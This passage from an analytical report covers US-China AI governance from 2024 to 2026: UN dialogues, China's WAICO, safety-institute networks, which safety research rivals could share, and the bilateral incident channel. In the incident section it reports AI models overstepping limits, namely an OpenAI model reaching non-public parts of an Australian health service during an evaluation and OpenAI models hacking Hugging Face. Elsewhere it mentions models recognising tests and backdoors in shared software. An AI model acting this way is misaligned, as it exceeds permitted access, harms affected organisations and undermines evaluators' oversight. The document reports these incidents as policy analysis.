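The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that many governments are less worried about a shared catastrophe than the scientists who advise them are, or at least see falling behind as the more immediate problem. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet arranged any session after that.

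The three scientific bodies also share many members. Bengio holds a leading position in all of them. The computer scientists Teresa Ludermir, from Brazil, and Bernhard Schölkopf, from Germany, sit on the UN panel and advise the International AI Safety Report, while Yao and Zhang advise that report and help steer the Singapore Consensus. Such a small network can quickly spread a common account of the risks. But when the three bodies agree, governments are often hearing from the same people, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups.

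### Two leaders, two organisations

China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva dialogue ended. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says WAICO will guide AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction "for the benefit of all humanity".

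*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) puts the number of founding members at 38 and says China was the first to approve the agreement. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

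WAICO isn't a scientific body, since its agreement sets up a council of member states and a secretariat but no panel of experts, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece. It covers only civilian AI. Managing risks is one of its four purposes, but most of its work will be practical: matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source software.

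WAICO's council will first try to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then be enough. China could therefore pass a disputed decision with 17 partners, and no country would have a veto. The voting rules at IIASA, the East-West research institute, prevented either side from deciding alone, but the United States is not a member of WAICO, so there is no American side for such rules to protect.

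The agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it. Magliveras warns that if others are slow to ratify, a body meant to be global could at first be little more than an arrangement between two states.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's claim that WAICO answers the call of the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. At the same conference, Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents WAICO as an attempt to shape AI rules outside the UN, although WAICO's agreement includes a promise to support the UN process.

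China's claim to champion global governance brings it members and probably customers. China is using the claim for its own ends, but a country with few AI specialists may still benefit from a training place. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were dismissive of WAICO, and one view was that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomatic promises.

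At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). He also warned that partnering with "authoritarian" regimes never pays off in the long term, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

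Scientists' reports don't control anything, so the objection doesn't really apply to them. But American officials seem to fear that a panel's findings will become the basis for rules. Magliveras gives that fear some support, arguing that the UN could draw on WAICO's work if it ever drafted a legal instrument.

Washington also has a coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 members after its summit in June 2026. Kazakhstan joined it that month and signed the WAICO agreement in July, so countries don't yet have to choose between the two. But neither organisation gives American and Chinese scientists a place to meet.

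### What allies do together

The US government shares technical work on AI safety with friendly countries. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government teams that study and test advanced AI. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not invited to be a founding member, and its institutions formed their own counterpart in February 2025.

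The US Department of Commerce said the network would help its members harmonise their methods and avoid duplicating work. The institutes ran a joint trial test using software that Britain and Singapore had built. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, which they had carried out before its full release. Chinese and American officials have done nothing comparable in public.

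Several members then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The new name replaces a reference to a danger with a description of a method. The American government could stay in a group that measured AI systems even after its vice president had mocked concern about safety. Cooperation between allies, at least, doesn't seem to depend on describing AI as a shared risk. The new name may also make the work easier to defend in Washington. American officials similarly defended the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988 as a way to catch cheating.

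### Which research can rivals share?

A shared assessment summarises what researchers have already published, while joint research produces new results and usually requires partners to reveal more to each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, published in April 2025, examines how dangerous such cooperation would be. Ben Bucknall of Oxford University and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum led the work.

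"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" considers four ways in which a country could regret working with a rival. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. The rival could also use its access to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw (a backdoor) in shared software. The paper then assesses these risks in four areas of research.

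| Area | Example | Why sharing could be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | It checks a claim that the developer has already made | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself, or a backdoor lets a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | It writes down what all sides already know | Countries push for standards that favour their own companies |
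| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or a shared computing centre | Much of the software is already public | A partner uses the computers to build something harmful |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's abilities | Tests for false or biased answers need no secrets | Tests for hacking or weapons skills do, and good testing methods can improve a rival's models |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't rule out cooperation on the latter two.

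A rival could learn new ways to improve its own models during a joint evaluation, because testers try to find the most a model can do. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Developers could use this testing technique to improve their products, and some have since built it into their models' standing instructions.

Verification can avoid exposing secrets if the partners limit in advance what an inspector can see. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over one another's territory, permitted only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. A similar device might report how many chips a data centre was using without revealing what they were computing. But designing it could require detailed knowledge of each country's chips, which are one of the main things the two governments compete over.

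Bucknall and Siddiqui also note that the United States described its basic electronic locks for nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Each country benefited if the other's weapons could not be detonated without authorization, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Such cases may be rare in AI, judging by the example of training on human feedback.

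The comparison covers only the risks and leaves the benefits to later work. In the model's terms, it estimates K but not B, the benefit of a shared finding, so its ranking can't show which research is most worth doing. Verification research would be extremely valuable if the two governments wanted to limit AI and needed to detect cheating. Until then, it would mainly serve as preparation, as seismology research did before there was a test ban treaty.

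Research on testing might have a larger immediate benefit, since both the Singapore scientists and the International AI Safety Report warn that models can recognise a test. Bucknall and Siddiqui see less risk in basic research on why evaluations fail than in joint tests of particular models. A Chinese team and an American team could study how small, public models detect tests, which would reveal nothing about their countries' best systems. This seems the most promising subject because both sides need the answer and can get it without giving each other access to their laboratories.

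Siddiqui and his co-authors have an interest in finding room for cooperation. He and one of the co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and Bengio is another co-author. The Singapore Consensus cites their paper to support its claim that safety research is often in everyone's interest. Their classification of risks is still credible because it gives governments reasons to refuse cooperation as well as reasons to agree to it.

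Official secrecy may also have raised K since they wrote. Tanner and colleagues describe an American executive order of June 2026 that creates a classified process for identifying the most capable models, with the National Security Agency among the lead agencies. The agency that sets technical standards has only a consultative role. The following month, at a UN technology summit in Geneva, CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating AI. China is proposing cooperation in an area that the United States increasingly treats as a security matter.

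### Joint papers without a joint laboratory

University researchers have cooperated more than their governments have. Bucknall and Siddiqui report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The figures stop at 2022 because later data were incomplete, so they cover little of the period since the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October of that year. They also don't show how many of the joint papers deal with loss of control.

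In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 co-authors published an article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, calling for more safety research and stronger government oversight. The co-authors included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang of Tsinghua. The article was an important statement by people in rival countries, but it reported no joint experiment. The same is true of the Singapore Consensus, whose three lead writers work at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI.

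Official agreements offer such researchers little help. The US-China science and technology agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. When the governments renewed it that December, they left out critical and emerging technologies, which for the United States include AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. The new text also strengthens protections for intellectual property and researchers' safety. Leaving out the subjects on which leaks would matter most made the agreement easier to defend in Washington.

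The agreement governs cooperation between government agencies, so two professors don't need it to write a paper together. They do have to check sanctions lists and export rules, and probably find private funding. For example, an American university working on tests with the blacklisted Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence might need a licence to send it software or equipment.

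## The official US-China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

Only officials can warn a rival state about a dangerous AI incident or promise to keep AI out of nuclear decisions. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold another formal session until September 2026, in New York. Within days, that session led to a regular dialogue and an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to alert the other to a serious AI incident.

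### One day in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the talks in California in November 2023. China had broken off the climate talks the year before, and AI was a new subject that both leaders could use to show that relations were improving.

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side. A diplomat, the head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side, which included officials from China's science, industry and internet agencies. The Americans wanted to compare how the two countries assess the risks of advanced models. The Chinese delegation treated AI as one part of the wider relationship and protested American restrictions on China's technology industry. The White House said afterwards that its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI.

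An engineer who wants to know how the other side checks whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs to talk to someone who runs such checks, because a diplomat would have to send the question home. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss a nuclear test ban could at least argue over the same seismic records. In 2024 each government published its own account of the meeting, and they set no date for another. That August, Chinese officials said a second round would follow when the time was right, but it never took place under Biden.

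The two governments found it easier to agree on nonbinding resolutions at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI that July.

### A sentence about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes it to the Geneva talks, but this is hard to confirm because the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had reported agreement on the same principle in April, before the Geneva talks.

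The sentence covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If software that reads satellite and radar data tells a president that 40 missiles will land in 12 minutes, and the president orders a counterattack, a person has controlled the decision, even though everything that person believed about the attack came from the software. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised more broadly to keep people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision.

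Nobody can check from abroad whether a country is keeping the Lima promise. But leaders have their own reasons not to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so neither side gave up much by making the promise. In the sharing model, the benefit (B) was modest and the harm from leakage (K) was close to zero.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS has suggested building on the promise by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Russia, and agreeing on more detailed rules for assessing risk. Sun accepts that governments will not completely ban AI from nuclear command and communication systems, and wants the two countries to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

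### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The Trump administration held no formal AI talks with China during its first 20 months. Its interest grew in the spring of 2026 because the newest models could find security flaws in software. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), an essay published the day before the leaders met, reports that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades. According to the essay, Chinese models will probably have similar abilities soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

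An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established think tank in Beijing, also cited Mythos as evidence that managing AI's risks had become a global issue. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards rules that work. Unlike years of general warnings, Mythos gave experts in both countries a specific, recent example of a danger that officials could picture hitting their own banks.

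Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's most important achievements and said their aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

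Governments find misuse by non-state groups the easiest shared danger to discuss. But any serious attempt to keep powerful models away from criminals has to address models that anyone can download, and Chinese companies release many of the best ones. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts the need for cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control, but warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. A rule that looks neutral to an American official could therefore harm China much more than the United States.

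The summit also left the content of any agreement vague. The Next Web notes that the governments had never publicly defined the "standard guardrails" they were said to have discussed. Bessent said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", which ORF Middle East took to mean that cooperation depended on American superiority. Leaders who accept talks on shared risks only while they are ahead have less reason to continue once their rival catches up, even though the danger would then be greater.

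### Two texts from one state visit

In July the governments were planning a session for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The session took place in New York a few days before he arrived. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the delegations, as they did in the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

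Unlike in 2024, the delegations matched in rank, but economic officials led both. The trade mechanism gave the AI talks regular meetings and the attention of both presidents. It also exposed them to trade disputes, so a collapse of the tariff truce could stop discussion of AI incidents even if nobody had objected to the discussion itself.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes how Trump contradicted the impression his negotiators had given. Bessent had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, the day of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi, standing beside him at the White House, then said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN General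 Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The governments nonetheless announced an agreement, each in its own words. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House text, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives China's version.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
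| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

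Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Most researchers use the word for a future system that would surpass people at nearly everything. The wording could matter in a dispute. If fraudsters used an ordinary chatbot to imitate a finance minister, China could call it an AI-related incident, while an American official could reasonably doubt that it involved superintelligence. The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue wrote their glossaries to prevent such misunderstandings, but the two governments could not agree on a name for the subject.

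Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Like Trump, he was willing to have a channel to Beijing but did not accept that AI needed international rules.

China also said in its statement that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News. Neither government has explained how the AI channel would connect with the military one, although an AI incident could easily begin on a military network.

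### What counts as an incident?

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements about the channel do not specify who will staff it, what either government must report, or what anyone should do after an alert.

Staffing is difficult because many agencies have part of the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists American candidates including the agency that sets AI testing standards, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department, the Treasury and the State Department. No single agency clearly tests models, decides on releases and also handles risk talks with a rival. China divides the work among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. An alert could reach an office without the skill to judge it, or one without the authority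 to act.

Two incidents in 2026 show how hard it is to set a threshold. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. That summer OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, American officials would have had to decide whether the incident was a matter of national security, and the September texts contain no test for deciding that.

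The hardest part may be deciding whether to believe an alert. Suppose software from an American laboratory shuts down part of China's power grid, and officials in Beijing think there is a 30 percent chance that Washington did it on purpose. The Americans call to say that it was an accident. Beijing believes that Washington would always call after an accident, and that it would also make a false call after half of its deliberate attacks. The chance that this attack was deliberate is then

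(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 18 percent.

The call lowers the figure from 30 percent to nearly one in five, which is still high when the other side may be starting a war. If Beijing thinks Washington would make a false call after every attack, the call is uninformative and the figure stays at 30 percent.

If officials expect a call after every accident, they will conclude that an attack was deliberate when no call comes. But the laboratory may not have told anyone in Washington. A channel between governments therefore depends on companies reporting their accidents quickly.

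The caller can be more convincing by giving away something a real attacker would withhold, such as the addresses of the computers involved or a way to lock the system out. This information might also reveal how the laboratory's systems work, which would raise K just when the alert has to be believed.

Cold War agreements dealt with some of these problems. The political scientist Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. He warns that the United States and China still lack a shared idea of which incidents deserve notice and how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. The country that owned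 the weapon had to try to make it harmless. From 1988 both governments had centres, staffed around the clock, to handle such messages.

Nuclear incidents are easier to define than AI incidents. Each country knew roughly how many warheads it had and who was guarding them, whereas thousands of people may be running copies of an AI model at any moment, some through stolen accounts.

### A pledge on theft and a call nobody took

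The two governments have made a similar agreement before. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. They also set up regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline for disputes. Officials had met three times by the end of 2016.

The promise seemed to work at first. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer foreign networks, although the decline had begun about a year before the promise. In November 2018, during the trade war, a senior National Security Agency official said that China was breaking the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long hacking campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations.

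The pledge may have strengthened a change that China was already making for its own reasons, including a reorganisation of its armed forces, so it is a little unfair to call it a plain failure, as people often do. But it didn't last once hostility returned, and the two governments had not agreed on how to prove a breach.

The other precedent concerns the secure line between the US and Chinese defence ministries, which dates from 2008. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Wei did not take the call, and China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

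The equipment worked, but Chinese leaders treated answering as a favour to the caller, much as Wang Yi had treated the climate talks. A warning about a runaway AI system is different because it mainly protects the country that receives it. Beijing would lose more by refusing such a call than it did by refusing Austin's, but it might not know what the call was about until it answered.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

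Bessent described what he wanted from the next session on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He thought the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would move the dialogue forward. China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned pre-release testing or human judgment.

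Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session. The governments had announced no date for one by 17 November, and a week later a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month.

That meeting produced a further promise, though the evidence for it comes mainly from Bessent. The next day he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a more general call by Xi for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. *US, China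 Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Bessent and Xi are not reported to have used that phrase.

Bessent's promise goes well beyond the Lima sentence because it also covers conventional weapons. However, he worded it in two ways, speaking at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of not launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved. If a general approves an attack and 500 drones then choose their own targets, the general's approval is enough under the narrower wording, but under the broader one somebody may have to approve each target. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control".

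The channel faced two shocks that month. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had resigned after reports of an affair with a woman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. In 1999, the Cox Report's accusations had helped end the exchange between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories, but this time the presidents still met, and Bessent said that they did not discuss the Huang case.

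This is weak evidence that the AI channel is durable. The leaders had many other reasons to meet, including tariffs, farm exports and Iran, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm personal relationship that both men wanted to display. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, but that is little assurance for a channel that has to outlast them. Officials have also not publicly exchanged any technical results, so a crisis would have little to interrupt yet.

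### Copied models

On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before the New York talks became public, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale". The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company can open many accounts with an American developer and collect answers to millions of questions. Training on those answers gives its own model much of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost, without access to the original model's code or internal settings.

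Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials at talks in July had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had closed part of the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

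The 2015 pledge might not cover distillation even if both governments still honoured it. It concerned stolen trade secrets, whereas a model's answers go to anyone who pays for them. Lawyers could argue about whether using thousands of false accounts to break a company's terms of use amounts to theft.

The dispute affects the safety talks in two opposite ways. If Chinese companies can already learn so much by buying answers, a careful exchange about testing methods would add little to what they know, and leaks from a dialogue would do less harm than critics fear. But the accusation also raises K politically. An American official who shares anything with Beijing weeks after accusing Chinese companies of mass copying will have to explain to Congress why sharing doesn't reward them.

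### Chips for safety

Some people hope for a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would relax its limits on selling advanced chips to China and China would accept commitments on AI safety in return. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg.

Shortly before the leaders discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total, The Next Web reported. None had been shipped by the time of the summit. Nobody has shown that Washington asked for safety commitments in return.

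Such a bargain would be hard to enforce because a chip keeps working after the buyer breaks a promise. Suppose a Chinese safety commitment would be worth 1 unit to the United States if China kept it, and American officials think there is a 40 percent chance of that. Its expected value to them is 0.4 units, so they should refuse if supplying the chips would lose them more than 0.4 units of advantage. Delivering the chips in small lots, each after a check on the commitment, would improve the odds by turning a single trade into a repeated exchange. But scientists have yet to develop a reliable check that both governments would accept.

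American chips may also be losing their value as a bargaining tool, since Washington has less to offer or threaten with if China is willing to do without them. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, although he thought it was many years behind.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and recommends combining narrow talks with maximum pressure through chip export controls. McGuire thinks China will take safety seriously only when it can't catch up without American consent. This argument depends on pressure making a rival more cooperative, but the Chinese survey experiments on American trade barriers found that people wanted to retaliate. The strategy would also signal to Beijing that accepting safety talks means accepting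 that it is losing.

In practice, the administration has kept the AI talks separate from export controls. Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and the Commerce Department kept tightening its export rules. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had put Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia on its export blacklist. This separation keeps the talks from producing a bad bargain, but it also means Chinese officials must explain at home why they are cooperating with a government that is trying to slow China down.

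### Is safety a cover for containment?

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls further, and it did.

The charge has support outside China. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, the organisation that China launched in July. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's attempt to use them to defend itself against a cyberattack. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Strict testing rules would also benefit the large American companies that recommend them, because smaller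 rivals would find it harder to afford to comply.

But these facts don't show that the dangers are invented. American companies warned the Security Council about their own products, and the UN's scientific panel, whose members include Chinese experts, found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. A government can sincerely believe in a danger and still choose the remedies that hurt its rival most. The United States and China both seem to be doing this. Washington stresses the risk of criminals getting dangerous models, which leads to limits on open models. Beijing stresses access and human control, which lets it look responsible while its companies win customers abroad.

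Cai's conditions for cooperation address this suspicion. Each side would share the same kinds of information, such as incident reports and testing methods, and the talks would cover only a short list of serious dangers. China would not accept risk rules that the United States had written alone. American critics would want assurance that Chinese officials can speak for the companies whose models they describe. A dialogue could meet both sides' conditions more easily if the governments wrote the list of subjects together, which they have not done in public.

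### Exchange, alerts or limits?

The dialogue has limited time for three competing kinds of proposal. They differ in how much each government would have to reveal and in whether either could tell if the other was cheating.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries should hold technical exchanges alongside their competition, on narrow subjects where they clearly share the risk. Xiao's examples include comparing methods for testing models and running scenario exercises, jointly or in parallel. In a parallel exercise, each country could give its own models the same public set of hacking tasks, then discuss why the tests gave misleading results without revealing any scores. Kyle Chan of Brookings also suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. K would be low, but the exchange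 would need engineers in the room, and the 2024 meeting showed that their attendance is not guaranteed.

An alert system needs less preparation and has more political support, since both presidents have approved it. Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who wrote the Caixin column, calls it a good first step but points out that an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent wants to compare tests before release, which is close to Abiri's proposal, but Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

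Limits that both countries accept would do most to reduce the danger and are the hardest to agree on. At the Security Council, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a sequence in which governments would start with small bans that everyone could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have begun near the end of this sequence, with an alert system and a few promises about human control that neither can check.

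Starting with alerts is defensible, because an accident could happen before verification research is finished. However, the alert channel will work badly until technical staff on both sides agree on what counts as an incident, and they are unlikely to agree without comparing tests. Technical exchange is therefore the most useful next step, even for a government that cares only about alerts.

Kimmel's 2026 expert poll can suggest subjects worth raising, but it is too small to rank them reliably. It covered 12 topics and had only 13 respondents: seven former officials and six people who work on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. One changed answer would move a result by almost eight percentage points. If nine of the 13 backed a topic, the true share among similar experts could be anywhere from about 39 to 91 percent, even if the 13 were a random sample.

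The future of the talks may depend more on timing than on their agenda. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip limits and the unfinished tariff deal among the strains on the relationship. If the truce fails, Bessent and He Lifeng will have to decide whether the officials who handle AI incidents should keep meeting without them.
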